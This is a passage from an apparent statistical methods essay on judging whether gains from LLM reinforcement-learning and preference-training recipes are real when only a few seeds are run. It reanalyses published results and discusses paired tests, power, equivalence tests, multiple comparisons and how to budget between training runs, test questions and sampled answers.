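Researchers often train both methods with the same seeds, say 0, 1 and 2, and compare them seed by seed. A paired t-test then works on the three differences. With mean difference d and standard deviation s_d, t is d / (s_d/√3) with 2 degrees of freedom, and the 95% interval is d ± 2.48 s_d. With 2 degrees of freedom the p-value has a simple formula:

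p = 1 − t/√(t² + 2), for positive t

Pairing runs by seed helps when a seed raises or lowers both methods' scores by the same amount, because subtracting one score from the other removes that shared effect. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives the example of a seed that starts the learner in a difficult state, which affects everything it learns afterwards.

Pairing reduces the degrees of freedom from 4 to 2, so with equal standard deviations, the paired interval is narrower only if the correlation between the two methods' scores is above about 0.58. De Winter likewise considers the paired test feasible for extremely small samples if the correlation within pairs is high. The paired permutation test is even weaker than the unpaired one, because flipping the signs of the three differences gives only eight arrangements and a smallest two-sided p of 2/8 = 0.25.

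Whether a correlation of 0.58 is realistic depends on what the seed controls. The seed can give both methods the same training questions in the same order and the same initial values for any weights that training adds. If it also selects the training prompts, as in the WinDOM experiments, an unusually useful selection could help both methods. But once the methods' rules differ at some step, their updates differ too, and from then on even identical random numbers select different answers.

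Training the same recipe twice with the same seed may still give different results. In *When Correct Solutions Repeat*, Cao, Wen and Chen (2026) trained two GRPO baselines with seed 42 and the same settings, one for their main comparison and one for a later experiment. On the same 90 competition problems, the two models scored 34.99 and 32.64 on a measure that averages success over different numbers of attempts. Some of that gap is answer noise, because the tests sampled answers without a fixed seed. Matching runs by seed does not remove the answer noise or whatever made the training diverge.

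The 2019 guide by Colas and colleagues always treats runs of different algorithms as unpaired. That is cautious, but a paired test is still valid when runs paired by seed are uncorrelated, although it has less power than an unpaired test.

It is a mistake to choose between the two tests after seeing the scores. If the two methods' scores are independent and normally distributed, three pairs will show a correlation beyond ±0.71 half the time. One test's interval will then often be much narrower than the other's by chance.

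### How large a true gap three runs can detect

Planning formulas usually assume that σ is known. With three runs per model, 80% power at the 5% level then requires a true gap of (1.96 + 0.84) × √(2/3) σ = 2.3σ. This is too small, because σ has to be estimated from the same few runs. The multiplier rises from 1.96 to 2.78, and the pooled deviation is sometimes much larger than σ, which hides real gaps. An exact calculation for the pooled test gives about 3.1σ, or about 1.8 points if σ is 0.57 points, as the pooled deviation of A and B suggests.

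For smaller gaps, Colas and colleagues simulated 10,000 comparisons for each case. These are their results for bell-shaped scores with equal σ and three runs each:

| True gap | Pooled t-test detects it | Welch's test detects it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5σ | 7% | 5% |
| 1σ | 16% | 12% |
| 2σ | 47% | 37% |

Low power also makes the gaps that reach significance too large on average. Suppose the true gap is 1σ and, for simplicity, σ is known. The standard error is 0.82σ, so an observed gap is significant only above 1.96 × 0.82σ = 1.60σ. Every significant result in the right direction therefore overstates the true gap by at least 60%. About 23% of experiments reach significance, and their average gap is 2.08σ, roughly twice the true one. At 80% power, the average overstatement would be about 12%.

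σ nearly always has to be estimated, so a gap can also pass the test because the standard deviations from three runs happen to be too small. The published gap is then probably too large and its error bars too narrow.

Low power also increases the share of significant results that are false positives. If half of the methods researchers test are truly 1σ better than the baseline and half are no better, the pooled test flags 15.5% of the first group and 5% of the second, so about a quarter of the significant results are false positives. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* cites simulations in which the true error rate for a p-value of 0.05 may be as high as 26%.

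### Three published gaps

**MLToolBench.** Yu and colleagues compared a baseline that rewards a model during training only for the final outcome with their method, SPICE, which adds a reward for each tool call. The three baseline runs succeeded in 48.0%, 46.8% and 48.8% of attempts, averaging 47.9 ± 1.0, against 68.7 ± 0.6 for SPICE. The gap of 20.8 points has a standard error of 0.67, and Welch's interval runs from about 19 to 23 points, with p below 0.0001.

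The gap is about 25 pooled deviations, when 2.27 would be enough. With 4 degrees of freedom σ could plausibly be 2.87 times the pooled deviation, or 2.4 points, and the gap would still be more than ten standard errors. Three runs are plenty here. (A permutation test would still give 0.10.)

This establishes the gap for reinforcement learning from one shared checkpoint, on these tasks. The in-domain benchmark has 25 tasks with ten attempts each, so 20.8 points correspond to 52 extra successes, which must be spread over at least six tasks. The evidence from the ten out-of-domain tasks is weaker. SPICE leads there by 48.0 ± 1.0 to 43.0 ± 1.0, which gives p = 0.004 and an interval from 2.7 to 7.3 points. But 5 points on 100 attempts is only five successes, which could all come from a single task where the model went from three successes to eight. A reader can infer from the seeds that the lead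 would probably recur on the same ten tasks, but not whether it would appear on ten others.

**VEPO.** In *The Illusion of Diversity*, Fu, Lin and colleagues (2026) introduce VEPO, which adds a bonus to GRPO to encourage variety among correct answers. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with each method on seeds 0, 1 and 2, and report average accuracy over six mathematics benchmarks of 48.4 ± 0.46 for GRPO and 50.6 ± 0.60 for VEPO. VEPO scored 2.1, 2.4 and 2.1 points higher on the three seeds.

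Their mean is 2.2 and their standard deviation is 0.17, so the paired interval is 2.2 ± 0.43, or about 1.8 to 2.6 points, with p = 0.002. If we ignore the pairing, the standard error is √((0.46² + 0.60²)/3) = 0.44 and the pooled interval is 2.2 ± 1.21, or about 1.0 to 3.4 points, with p = 0.007.

The paired interval is almost three times narrower because the two methods' scores have a correlation of about 0.98 across seeds. Each seed may affect both methods similarly, but unrelated scores would show a correlation at least this high in about 6% of three-seed experiments. Both intervals exclude zero, so the evidence for a gain doesn't depend on whether the scores are paired by seed, though the range of plausible gains does. A gain of between 1 and 3.4 points is the safer estimate.

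The 7-billion-parameter model's results add support. Its differences were +2.3, +2.4 and +1.9, with a paired interval of 1.5 to 2.9 and an unpaired one of 1.2 to 3.2. Fu and colleagues say that three seeds support repeatability "without strong seed-level significance claims", but these calculations suggest they could have made a slightly stronger claim about the average. The intervals leave out question noise, so these results apply only to the six benchmarks as they stand.

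**Cue-GRPO**, the method from Cao and colleagues, changes how GRPO distributes credit among correct answers so that rarer kinds of solution count for more. It aims to solve more problems when a model gets many attempts. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model and tested it with 256 answers to each of 90 problems from AIME, a mathematics competition. Pass@1 is the expected share of problems solved in a single attempt. Pass@256 is the share solved at least once in 256 attempts, shown in the table as a number of problems.

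| Seed | Pass@1, GRPO | Pass@1, Cue-GRPO | Difference | Solved in 256 attempts, GRPO | Solved in 256 attempts, Cue-GRPO | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 8.4% | 8.3% | −0.1 | 39 | 42 | +3 |
| 42 | 7.6% | 8.6% | +1.0 | 43 | 47 | +4 |
| 123 | 8.7% | 8.2% | −0.5 | 40 | 42 | +2 |

In its main experiment, which uses seed 42, the paper reports that Cue-GRPO beats GRPO at every number of attempts, including by 1.0 points at one attempt (pass@1). It concludes that the gain at many attempts does not reduce performance at few. The other two seeds do not support the 1.0-point gain. Across all three seeds, the mean difference in pass@1 is 0.13 points, with a paired interval from −1.8 to 2.1.

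The paper also reports a significance test for seed 42. Cue-GRPO produced more correct answers than GRPO on 29 problems and fewer on 15, with 46 ties, and a sign test gives p = 0.049. The mean difference was 2.52 correct answers out of 256 (95% interval 1.14 to 4.09), which is the same 1.0% pass@1 gain in other units. The test resamples problems and holds the two models fixed. It supports the claim that one checkpoint is better than the other at single attempts, but the retrained models show that this advantage did not extend to the training recipe in general.

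The evidence for the pass@256 gain is stronger. Cue-GRPO led by 3, 4 and 2 problems, an average of 3.3 percentage points. The paired interval is 0.6 to 6.1 points (p = 0.035), while the unpaired interval is −3.0 to 9.7 (p = 0.22). The conclusion therefore depends on whether a shared seed really moves both methods' scores in the same direction. The correlation between the two methods is +0.97 for pass@256 but −1.00 for pass@1, from the same six models. Correlations this extreme, in either direction, are expected with only three pairs, so neither is good evidence on that question. The gain is plausible and consistent in sign, but three seeds don't establish it without relying on the pairing.

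Seed 42 shows the largest gain on both measures. The paper describes the other two seeds as additional runs to check stability. Nobody had chosen them for a good result, so they are probably a better guide to the gain from a new run. With those two seeds alone, the pass@256 gain is 2.8 points instead of 4.4.

### "Not significant" does not mean "equal"

A p above 0.05 means the data are compatible with no difference, but they may be just as compatible with a large one. In the 2018 tutorial by Colas and colleagues, two variants of an algorithm for a simulated running robot averaged 3,523 and 4,905 over five runs each, and Welch's test gave p = 0.1. With five runs each, the chance of missing a true gap of the observed size was 51%. In a comparison with ten runs each, the averages were 3,690 and 5,323 and p was 0.0037.

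To support a claim that two methods perform equally well, a researcher needs an equivalence test. Before seeing the results, the researcher sets a margin, the largest difference that would not matter in practice. The researcher then runs two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one against the possibility that A is worse than B by more than the margin and one against the possibility that it is better by more than the margin. If both possibilities are rejected, the researcher can conclude that the methods are equivalent within the margin. This is the same as checking whether the 90% interval for the gap lies entirely inside the margin, since each test leaves 5% in one tail.

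With three runs per method, the 90% interval is the gap ± 1.74 pooled standard deviations. *QLPO*, the method for shortening answers, scored 69.0 ± 0.4 against 68.7 ± 0.5 for standard training. The pooled standard deviation is 0.45, so the interval is 0.3 ± 0.79, or −0.5 to 1.1 points. The methods are equivalent within a margin of 1.5 points, but the interval extends slightly past a margin of 1 point.

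With three runs per method, even two identical averages pass an equivalence test only if the margin exceeds 1.74 pooled standard deviations. Showing equivalence within 1 point therefore requires a pooled standard deviation below 0.57 points. Many comparisons on small benchmarks cannot meet that requirement, and the right conclusion is then that the experiment could not distinguish the methods.

Often a paper only needs to show that a new method is not much worse than an existing one, which takes one of the two one-sided tests. Fu and colleagues compared VEPO with a rival method, AEPO, at 7 billion parameters. VEPO's success rate within 32 attempts was 0.4 points higher, with a 95% interval from −0.3 to 1.1. They rightly call VEPO competitive, not superior, because a deficit of more than 0.3 points is unlikely but the interval includes zero.

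### Many comparisons and a few winners

A paper that tests one method on twelve benchmarks has twelve chances to produce a false positive. If there is no true difference on any benchmark and the tests are independent, the probability of at least one p-value below 0.05 is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. The most common remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which Colas and colleagues recommend in both of their guides. It divides the significance level by the number of tests or, equivalently, multiplies each p-value by that number.

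In their Cue-GRPO results, Cao and colleagues report success for eight numbers of attempts, from 1 to 256. In the paired test over three seeds, the smallest p-values are 0.035, for 256 attempts, and 0.11, for 128. Multiplying 0.035 by eight to correct for the eight tests gives 0.28, so no difference remains significant.

That correction is too strict here, because all eight figures come from the same answers and are correlated. Cue-GRPO was also designed for large numbers of attempts. If the researchers had named pass@256 in advance as the sole deciding measure, the p-value of 0.035 would need no correction. Because they didn't, a reader can't tell whether they would have picked a different measure if that one had come out well. The paper's preferred summary for the same models averages success over all numbers of attempts up to 256. Cue-GRPO leads on it in every seed, by 1.90, 2.86 and 0.63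 points, but p is 0.11.

With only three runs per model, correcting for multiple comparisons greatly increases the gap needed for significance. For six benchmarks, a Bonferroni correction lowers the significance level to 0.0083 and raises the required gap from 2.27 to 3.96 pooled standard deviations. Averaging the benchmarks within each run and testing only that average avoids the correction, which is why the VEPO calculation above uses a single test. Its result supports a claim about the average but doesn't show which of the six benchmarks improved.

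Result tables usually print the best score in each column in bold. This involves no statistical test, and some method gets the bold type even if all of them are equivalent. With five equally good variants and three runs each, the highest average is expected to be 0.67σ above the true mean. Choosing the best checkpoint by its test score inflates results in the same way.

Cao and colleagues also varied a setting that controls how strongly their method favors rare solutions. With one training run per value, the scores were 35.96, 36.19 and 35.28, and they single out the second value as the best. When they trained with that value on three seeds for the main comparison, the corresponding scores were 34.98, 37.00 and 33.92, a standard deviation of 1.6 points. The second value's lead of 0.23 points over the first is about one-seventh of that standard deviation, so the experiment gives almost no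 reason to prefer one over the other.

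## What happened when results were repeated

A gap that passes a test can still disappear when someone repeats the experiment. In a well-known example from before reinforcement learning became common for language models, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning That Matters*, trained one algorithm ten times on a simulated running robot, changing only the seed. They split the runs into two groups of five and plotted each group's average learning curve. The curves looked as if they came from two different algorithms. There are 126 ways to split ten runs into two groups of five, and some will always show a large gap, so the plot shows that five-run averages can mislead, but not how often they do.

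For language models, some researchers have tested released models again and others have repeated the training itself.

### Testing released models again

Hochlehnert and colleagues, whose retest supplied the MATH500 scores pooled earlier, tested existing models and trained none of their own. They used the same harness (the prompts, limits and scoring code around a model) for every model, because each original paper had used its own. They also ran each model ten times on two years of AIME and on AMC'23, an easier competition with 40 questions.

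The table shows how far seven reinforcement-learned models were ahead of R1-Distill, the model they all started from. The ± is the half-width of a 95% interval from Welch's test, calculated from the printed means and standard deviations. The table omits the two L1 models because they were trained to give shorter answers.

| Model | AIME'24 | AIME'25 | AMC'23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-RS1 | +0.2 ± 5.1 | −1.0 ± 4.5 | +3.5 ± 3.4 |
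| Open-RS2 | +2.6 ± 6.1 | +0.4 ± 5.1 | +1.5 ± 4.6 |
| Open-RS3 | +1.0 ± 4.4 | +2.4 ± 5.5 | −2.3 ± 4.5 |
| STILL-3 | +6.0 ± 4.9 | +1.7 ± 5.5 | +1.0 ± 4.5 |
| II-Thought | +3.3 ± 5.1 | +1.7 ± 4.4 | +8.0 ± 4.3 |
| FastCuRL | +7.6 ± 4.3 | +4.7 ± 4.3 | +7.3 ± 3.8 |
| DeepScaleR | +8.3 ± 5.5 | +8.0 ± 4.5 | +4.7 ± 4.0 |

The Open-RS developers had reported gains of 10–15% on the AIME, AMC and OlympiadBench benchmarks. In the retest, eight of the nine intervals for these models include zero. The ninth barely excludes it, and chance alone should produce about one such result in 21 comparisons.

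Hochlehnert and colleagues conclude that only DeepScaleR made robust gains across benchmarks. Their conclusion that most of the variants did not holds up well. It is harder to defend singling out DeepScaleR from the printed numbers, because FastCuRL also beats R1-Distill on all three competitions and on MATH500 and OlympiadBench. They discount FastCuRL because its gain shrank from AIME'24 to AIME'25, which they take as a sign of overfitting to the older questions. But the drop from 7.6 to 4.7 points has a standard error of 2.9, so it may be due to chance. They also plot the gains against the spread of R1-Distill's single runs, which is too strict a standard for averages of ten runs, because those are about three times as precise as one run.

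Reinforcement learning produced much larger gains when it started from base models, which have had no training in following instructions or imitating worked solutions. On MATH500, the Oat-Zero method raised a 1.5-billion-parameter base model from 51.7% to 73.5% and a 7-billion-parameter one from 64.3% to 79.4%. Gaps that large are clear without a careful test. Qwen, which made those base models, had already scored slightly higher with its own instruction-tuned versions, at 74.7% and 82.9%. Reinforcement learning probably had less to add to R1-Distill, which had already been trained on a stronger model's reasoning.

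Each recipe is represented by a single checkpoint, so the study can't distinguish a good recipe from a lucky training run. DeepScaleR's recipe might usually produce a smaller gain than this checkpoint shows, and the Open-RS recipes might usually produce larger ones. Scores also varied with hardware, as the same models' AIME'24 scores differed by up to 8 points across five computing clusters even after averaging over seeds. That is as much as the largest gain in the table.

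### Training the same recipe again

*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* reports repeated training runs, though with supervised rather than reinforcement learning. After weeks of comparing data sets and schedules for teaching a 35-billion-parameter model to reason in Greek, the researchers trained one configuration with three seeds, which changed the order of the data and the starting values of the LoRA weights. On a fixed set of 1,000 questions with greedy decoding, the three models scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. This 7.7-point range was wider than any of the single-run differences the researchers had been trying to explain.

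The detailed scores suggest that the low result came mostly from logic. The headline score is the average of the mathematics, commonsense and logic scores. Logic fell from 56.2 in the first run to 35.6 in the second, which accounts for 6.9 points of the 7.5-point drop in the headline score. The logic score is itself an average over statements that are true, false or undecidable. The paper reports that in one case a change of seed cut the share of true statements the model recognised from 84.7% to 17.3% but did not change its results on the other two kinds. Carried through both averages, that change alone lowers the headline score by 7.5 points. The low result may therefore reflect a model that answers "unknown" too readily rather than a general loss of ability. In the low run, the model also omitted the requested answer line on 41% of questions, compared with 10% and 3% in the other two runs.

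The paper suggests that roughly one run in three fails this way, but one failure in three runs is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate from 1% to 91%. The interval for σ is nearly as wide, from 2.3 to 27.7 points. One accuracy effect remained after the seed check, a difference of 6.9 points between recipes with and without a second training phase. This difference is smaller than the range between seeds, but it is based on 15 separately trained models, and a permutation test gave p = 0.0008.

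Gan, Cai and colleagues (2026) repeated a reinforcement-learning result in *A Learning-Rate-Gated Failure of GRPO*. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model to operate simple web pages, starting from a supervised checkpoint that solved 27 of 55 test episodes (49.1%). None of 18 GRPO runs with various settings clearly improved on it. When they extended the test to 275 episodes, one run looked 5.1 points better than the baseline of 44.7%. A McNemar test, which uses only the episodes where exactly one of the two models succeeds, gave p = 0.001.

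That test treats 275 episodes as independent, but they come from only 11 tasks. When the team resampled whole tasks instead, the interval for the gain reached down to zero. They then trained the same configuration with six seeds and tested each model on the original 55 episodes:

| Seed | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 49.1% | 52.7% | 45.5% | 49.1% | 50.9% | 50.9% |

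The average is 49.7%, practically the same as the baseline. The paper reports a 95% interval of 47.7% to 51.7%, using a multiplier of 1.96. For six runs the multiplier should be 2.57, which widens the interval to 47.1% to 52.3% but doesn't change the conclusion.

The gains of 5.1 and 0.6 points come from different sets of episodes, so the difference between them does not show how much the gain shrank. On the 55 episodes, the original gain was 3.6 points. It came from seed 2, which scored the highest of the six seeds. The other five average 49.1%, equal to the baseline. This pattern is expected after picking the best of 18 runs.

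In the same paper, Gan and colleagues had success applying the same training to ten tasks where the model succeeded more often with sampled answers than with greedy decoding, so reinforcement learning had successes to build on. Five of six runs improved on the 20% baseline by 12 to 22 percentage points, while the sixth fell to 14%.

### What separated from noise in 240 runs

The broadest comparison, *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026), put many training algorithms into one code base and used them to train Qwen models about 240 times. The main test was GSM8K, a set of 1,319 school mathematics problems, with greedy decoding.

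The largest experiment tested DPO, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers collected beforehand. Li trained 1.5-billion-parameter models with DPO and 19 variants of its formula, using five seeds for each, and compared every variant with the original. After a Bonferroni correction for 19 tests, the only significant difference was that the variant SimPO scored lower than DPO, at 38.2% against 49.8%.

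The experiment would have missed fairly large gains, so its data can't support the paper's conclusion that changing the formula brings negligible ones. With five runs on each side and DPO's standard deviation of 2.3 points, 80% power requires a true gap of about 4.6 points, or close to 8 with the correction, not the 1 point given in the paper. The best variant, ORPO, may well be better than DPO, since it led by 4.1 points with an uncorrected interval of roughly 1.3 to 6.9.

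Li also found that changing the seed had not changed the order of the training data, because the PyTorch component that supplies the data kept its default seed of 0. As a result, repeated runs of the supervised and preference-based methods were identical, with a deviation of ± 0.0. DPO, for example, scored exactly 51.18% with each of three seeds. After the bug was fixed, three new DPO runs averaged 49.08%, and none reached 51.18%.

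Twelve of the 20 variants in the large experiment ended with exactly the same training loss on all five seeds, which suggests that the bug affected that experiment too. The paper lists a nonzero deviation in accuracy for every variant and doesn't explain how identical training could produce it. The comparison is therefore less reliable than 100 runs would suggest.

The repaired runs are easier to interpret because the paper prints every score. SGRPO, a form of GRPO included for comparison, samples new answers during training, so its runs differed anyway. SFT is supervised training on correct solutions, and IPO and KTO are relatives of DPO.

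| Method | Three training runs | Mean | Printed deviation | Sample standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGRPO | 57.47, 57.92, 58.61 | 58.00 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| SFT | 53.90, 55.19, 53.98 | 54.36 | 0.59 | 0.72 |
| IPO | 52.54, 52.16, 52.01 | 52.24 | 0.22 | 0.27 |
| KTO | 51.33, 53.22, 48.90 | 51.15 | 1.77 | 2.17 |
| DPO | 49.58, 49.43, 48.22 | 49.08 | 0.61 | 0.75 |
| SimPO | 36.85, 38.06, 41.09 | 38.67 | 1.78 | 2.18 |

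The printed standard deviations use a divisor of n for five of the methods and n − 1 for SGRPO, so they are not comparable. The last column uses n − 1 throughout. Pooling the deviations in that column gives a standard deviation of 1.35 points with 12 degrees of freedom.

SimPO again scored below DPO, this time by 10.4 points. SGRPO scored 3.6 points above SFT, but the paper reports no test of that difference. Using the pooled standard deviation, the 95% interval is 1.2 to 6.0 points and p is about 0.006, so reinforcement learning probably helped on this benchmark. On MATH, a harder set of 5,000 problems, SGRPO, SFT, DPO, KTO and SimPO all scored within 0.54 points of one another. Question noise gives a single MATH score a standard error of about 0.6 points.

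The paper's most striking claim is that the ranking reverses with size, with SimPO last at 1.5 billion parameters and first at 7 billion. The larger models never had their seeds repaired, so each 7-billion-parameter score amounts to one training run. SimPO's lead over DPO at that size, 85.8% to 83.9%, could easily be training noise. Its 9.4-point lead over SFT is less likely to be noise, but most of it depends on how answers are extracted. The ranking no longer reverses under a more lenient extraction method, which gives DPO 85.0%, SimPO 81.0% and SFT 80.3%.

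### Where repeated training gave nearly the same score

Other researchers repeated their training and found little variation. Of these cases, *Correctness vs Efficiency* used the most compute, with each run of a 32-billion-parameter model taking about 44 hours on 256 H100 processors. Three runs trained with the complete set of program tests averaged 61.6 ± 0.2 on the LiveCodeBench benchmark, and three runs trained with only the smaller tests averaged 61.7 ± 0.5.

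The three models whose overall accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.2 points varied more on the hard problems, where 49.0 ± 3.3% of their attempts produced incorrect programs. There are 123 hard problems, so 3.3 points corresponds to about four of them. The paper's main finding concerns a different kind of failure, programs that run out of time or memory. Their share was 17.3 ± 1.3% with the smaller tests and 8.7 ± 0.9% with the complete set. The difference is more than nine standard errors, so three runs were more than enough to support that finding.

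Li Chen and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter model to click on the right part of a screen. Three GRPO runs of their best recipe differed by at most 0.9 points on 2,000 questions from the training domain, 0.6 points on a 1,530-question benchmark and 0.4 points (two questions) on a 510-question benchmark. Their tests were exactly repeatable, so all of this variation came from training. However, a range of 0.9 points across three runs is still compatible with a σ of about 3 points.

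They repeated only the winning recipe and state that its spread is smaller than its lead over the alternatives on every benchmark. This is true for the two external benchmarks in the seed check. In the training domain, the winning model and the supervised checkpoint of the same family both scored 76.5%, so there was no lead to compare with the spread.

Small deviations are not rare in this literature. In the comparisons of QLPO, VEPO and SPICE discussed earlier, the three-run deviations were all between 0.4 and 1.0 points.

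### Why some recipes vary more than others

Six sets of results differ in many ways at once:

| Study | Model size | Test questions | Learning rate | Standard deviation between training runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* | 35 billion | 1,000 | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.4 |
| Gan and colleagues | 4 billion | 55 | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.5 |
| Li, six methods pooled | 1.5 billion | 1,319 | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.35 |
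| *Correctness vs Efficiency*, smaller model | 7 billion | LiveCodeBench, ten answers each | 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.7–1.0 |
| *Correctness vs Efficiency*, larger model | 32 billion | LiveCodeBench, ten answers each | 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.2–0.5 |
| Li Chen and colleagues | 2 billion | 510 to 2,000 | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | about 0.2–0.5 |

**Benchmark size** explains some of the differences. The six web agents solved between 25 and 29 of 55 episodes, a small spread that gives a deviation of 2.5 points on so short a test. If retraining changes the outcome on each question independently, the deviation shrinks in proportion to the square root of the number of questions, so on 1,000 episodes it would be about 0.6 points, in line with the stable cases. The Greek result doesn't fit this explanation, because it came from 1,000 questions and the change affected a whole category of them at once. In such cases a longer test with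 the same mix of questions would hardly reduce the deviation. The screen-clicking study doesn't fit either, because its longest test had the widest of the three ranges, although with three runs that ordering could be luck.

**Model size** has weaker support, and two of the papers disagree about the direction of its effect. *Correctness vs Efficiency* links the larger deviations of its 7-billion-parameter models to their smaller size. When three training settings are pooled at each size, the larger deviation is roughly twice the smaller, but it would have to be 2.4 times as large to be significant. Li suggests instead that DPO becomes less stable as models grow, because the reported deviation rises from 0.61 points at 1.5 billion parameters to 2.01 at 3 billion. The second figure comes from two runs, 16.45% and 12.43%. The large DPO experiment at 1.5 billion parameters gave a deviation of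 2.27, which removes most of the contrast. In the table, the largest model has the highest deviation and the next largest has the lowest.

Starting every run from the same checkpoint doesn't explain why some results were stable and others weren't, because the stable and unstable cases both did this. Li Chen and colleagues began all three runs from identical weights and got very similar results, but the web agents also started from one checkpoint, and the Greek models started from one released model with new LoRA weights added. None of these studies repeated an earlier supervised stage along with the reinforcement learning, so they don't show how much noise the shared start leaves out.

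The **learning rate**, which sets how far each update moves the weights, has the most direct evidence, because one study varied it and kept the rest fixed. On their ten tasks with room to improve, Gan and colleagues trained two seeds at each of three rates:

| Learning rate | Seed 1 | Seed 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 32% | 38% |
| 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 34% | 42% |
| 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 14% | 38% |

At the highest learning rate, one run ended below the 20% baseline and the other ended at nearly twice the baseline. Larger updates may turn early chance differences into lasting ones, which could explain the gap. However, there were only two seeds per rate, and the difference in spread between rates was not statistically significant. Very high rates can also make the results agree again. On the original 11 tasks, both runs at 2 × 10⁻⁵ ended at 0%.

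Learning rates across the six rows of the main table are less informative. The Greek recipe has by far the highest rate and the largest deviation, but it trained LoRA weights, which are usually trained at much higher rates than a full model. The web agents and the screen-clicking model had similar rates but very different deviations.

**Answer format** may matter more than the papers' explanations suggest. In the Greek study, the run that most often left out the answer line also scored worst. Before any further training, Li's 3-billion-parameter model got 62.9% on GSM8K under lenient scoring, but only 10.7% when the answer had to appear in the exact form requested. Under such strict scoring, a slight difference in how often two training runs follow the format can move the score by several points, even if the models are equally good at mathematics. Researchers can check for this by scoring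 each run both ways, without retraining.

All of this evidence comes from checks that researchers chose to run and publish. Li Chen and colleagues repeated only their best recipe, and the coding study repeated three of its six reward settings, in one of three kinds of task. A team that wants to defend a gain has little reason to publish a seed check that undermines it. Selection can also make results look less repeatable than they are. The Greek paper focused on a range of 7.7 points, but a range of 0.7 would probably have appeared only in an appendix. Gan and colleagues retrained the configuration that had looked best, so its score was likely to fall towards the baseline.

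Li's repaired runs are the closest to an unselected sample, because every offline method at that size got three new seeds regardless of its first result. Li calls IPO the most stable method, but six methods with the same σ would show a contrast in spread as large as the one between IPO and SimPO about one time in five. If the six do share one σ, it is between 1.0 and 2.2 points for a 1.5-billion-parameter model on GSM8K.

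## Choosing how many runs, questions and answers to pay for

A team planning a comparison can spend its budget on more training runs, more test questions or more answers to each question. Extra answers are usually the cheapest, but they reduce only answer noise.

### What each purchase reduces

Suppose that a laboratory trains a recipe R times, tests every resulting model on the same N questions and samples K answers to each question. The variance of the overall mean, which is its standard error squared, is then

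Variance of the mean = T²/R + Q/N + A/(N × R × K)

T is the training noise, the standard deviation of the models' true scores across training runs. Q is the variance between questions in how often the model solves them. A is the variance between answers to the same question, averaged over questions. If the model solves a question with probability p, a single answer scores 1 or 0 with variance p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and zero when the model always or never succeeds. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) derives the question and answer terms for a single fixed model, but a claim about a training recipe also needs the training term.

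The formula leaves out the run-by-question interaction. Retraining can make some questions easier and others harder without changing the average, which adds a term I/(N × R). More runs or questions reduce this term, but more answers don't. An estimate of T from repeated runs on one benchmark already includes the interaction, so part of the measured training noise would shrink on a longer test.

For example, if training noise is 1.0 point and the test has 500 questions with a within-question variance of 0.10, one answer per question gives answer noise of √(0.10/500), or 1.41 points. Single-run scores then have a standard deviation of √(1.0² + 1.41²) = 1.73 points. Eight answers per question reduce the answer noise to 0.5 points and the standard deviation to 1.12. More answers would reduce the standard deviation further, but not below the 1.0 point that comes from training noise.

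In the gap between two recipes, the training and answer terms both double, but question noise partly cancels because both recipes face the same questions. If accuracy is near 70%, the total variance of one answer is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, which leaves Q = 0.11 and question noise of 1.48 points in a single score. Suppose also that the two recipes' success rates on individual questions have a correlation of 0.9. Then 90% of the question variance cancels in the gap. (For equal variances, the share that cancels always equals the correlation. Miller's worked example has a correlation of 0.5 and puts the reduction at a third, but the paper's own formula gives a half.)

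| Design for each recipe | Training variance | Question variance | Answer variance | Standard error of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 runs, 500 questions, 1 answer | 0.67 | 0.44 | 1.33 | 1.56 points |
| 6 runs, 500 questions, 1 answer | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.67 | 1.20 points |
| 3 runs, 500 questions, 8 answers | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.17 | 1.13 points |
| 3 runs, 2,000 questions, 1 answer | 0.67 | 0.11 | 0.33 | 1.05 points |
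| 6 runs, 500 questions, 8 answers | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.08 | 0.93 points |

Sampling eight answers per question helps slightly more than doubling the number of training runs. Asking 2,000 questions once each helps even more, and it takes half as many answers as asking 500 questions eight times. New questions reduce both question noise and answer noise, so they are better than repeated answers whenever suitable questions are available.

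With 500 questions, the standard error of this gap can't fall below 0.66 points, no matter how many models the laboratory trains. If the claim is about new questions of the same kind, the true gap must then be at least 1.9 points for the comparison to have 80% power.

The best number of answers depends on prices. If one training run costs as much as P evaluation runs, the most precise mean for a given budget comes from

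K = √(P × answer variance / training variance)

where both variances are for one run with one answer per question. In the example they are 2.0 and 1.0 squared points, so P = 50 gives K = 10. The exact value hardly matters. Five or twenty answers cost 7% more for the same precision, while a single answer costs more than twice as much.

### How large answer noise is

Wang measured these terms for more than 100,000 pairs of models. At the usual sampling temperatures of 0.7 to 1, answer noise in the gap was typically larger than question noise. On MATH500, question noise was usually less than half the size of answer noise. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software bugs from public code repositories, it was about one-sixth the size of answer noise for two training runs that started from the same checkpoint. Similar models tend to do badly on the same questions, so question noise largely cancels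 in the gap, but answer noise doesn't because the answers are sampled independently.

Pairing the questions and averaging several answers to each therefore lets a comparison detect smaller differences than either method does alone. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang calculates that two models scoring near 50% must differ by 11 points for significance with one answer per question and no pairing. Pairing alone lowers this to 8 points, as does averaging alone. Using both lowers it to between 2 and 4 points. These figures are for fixed models, so they leave out training noise.

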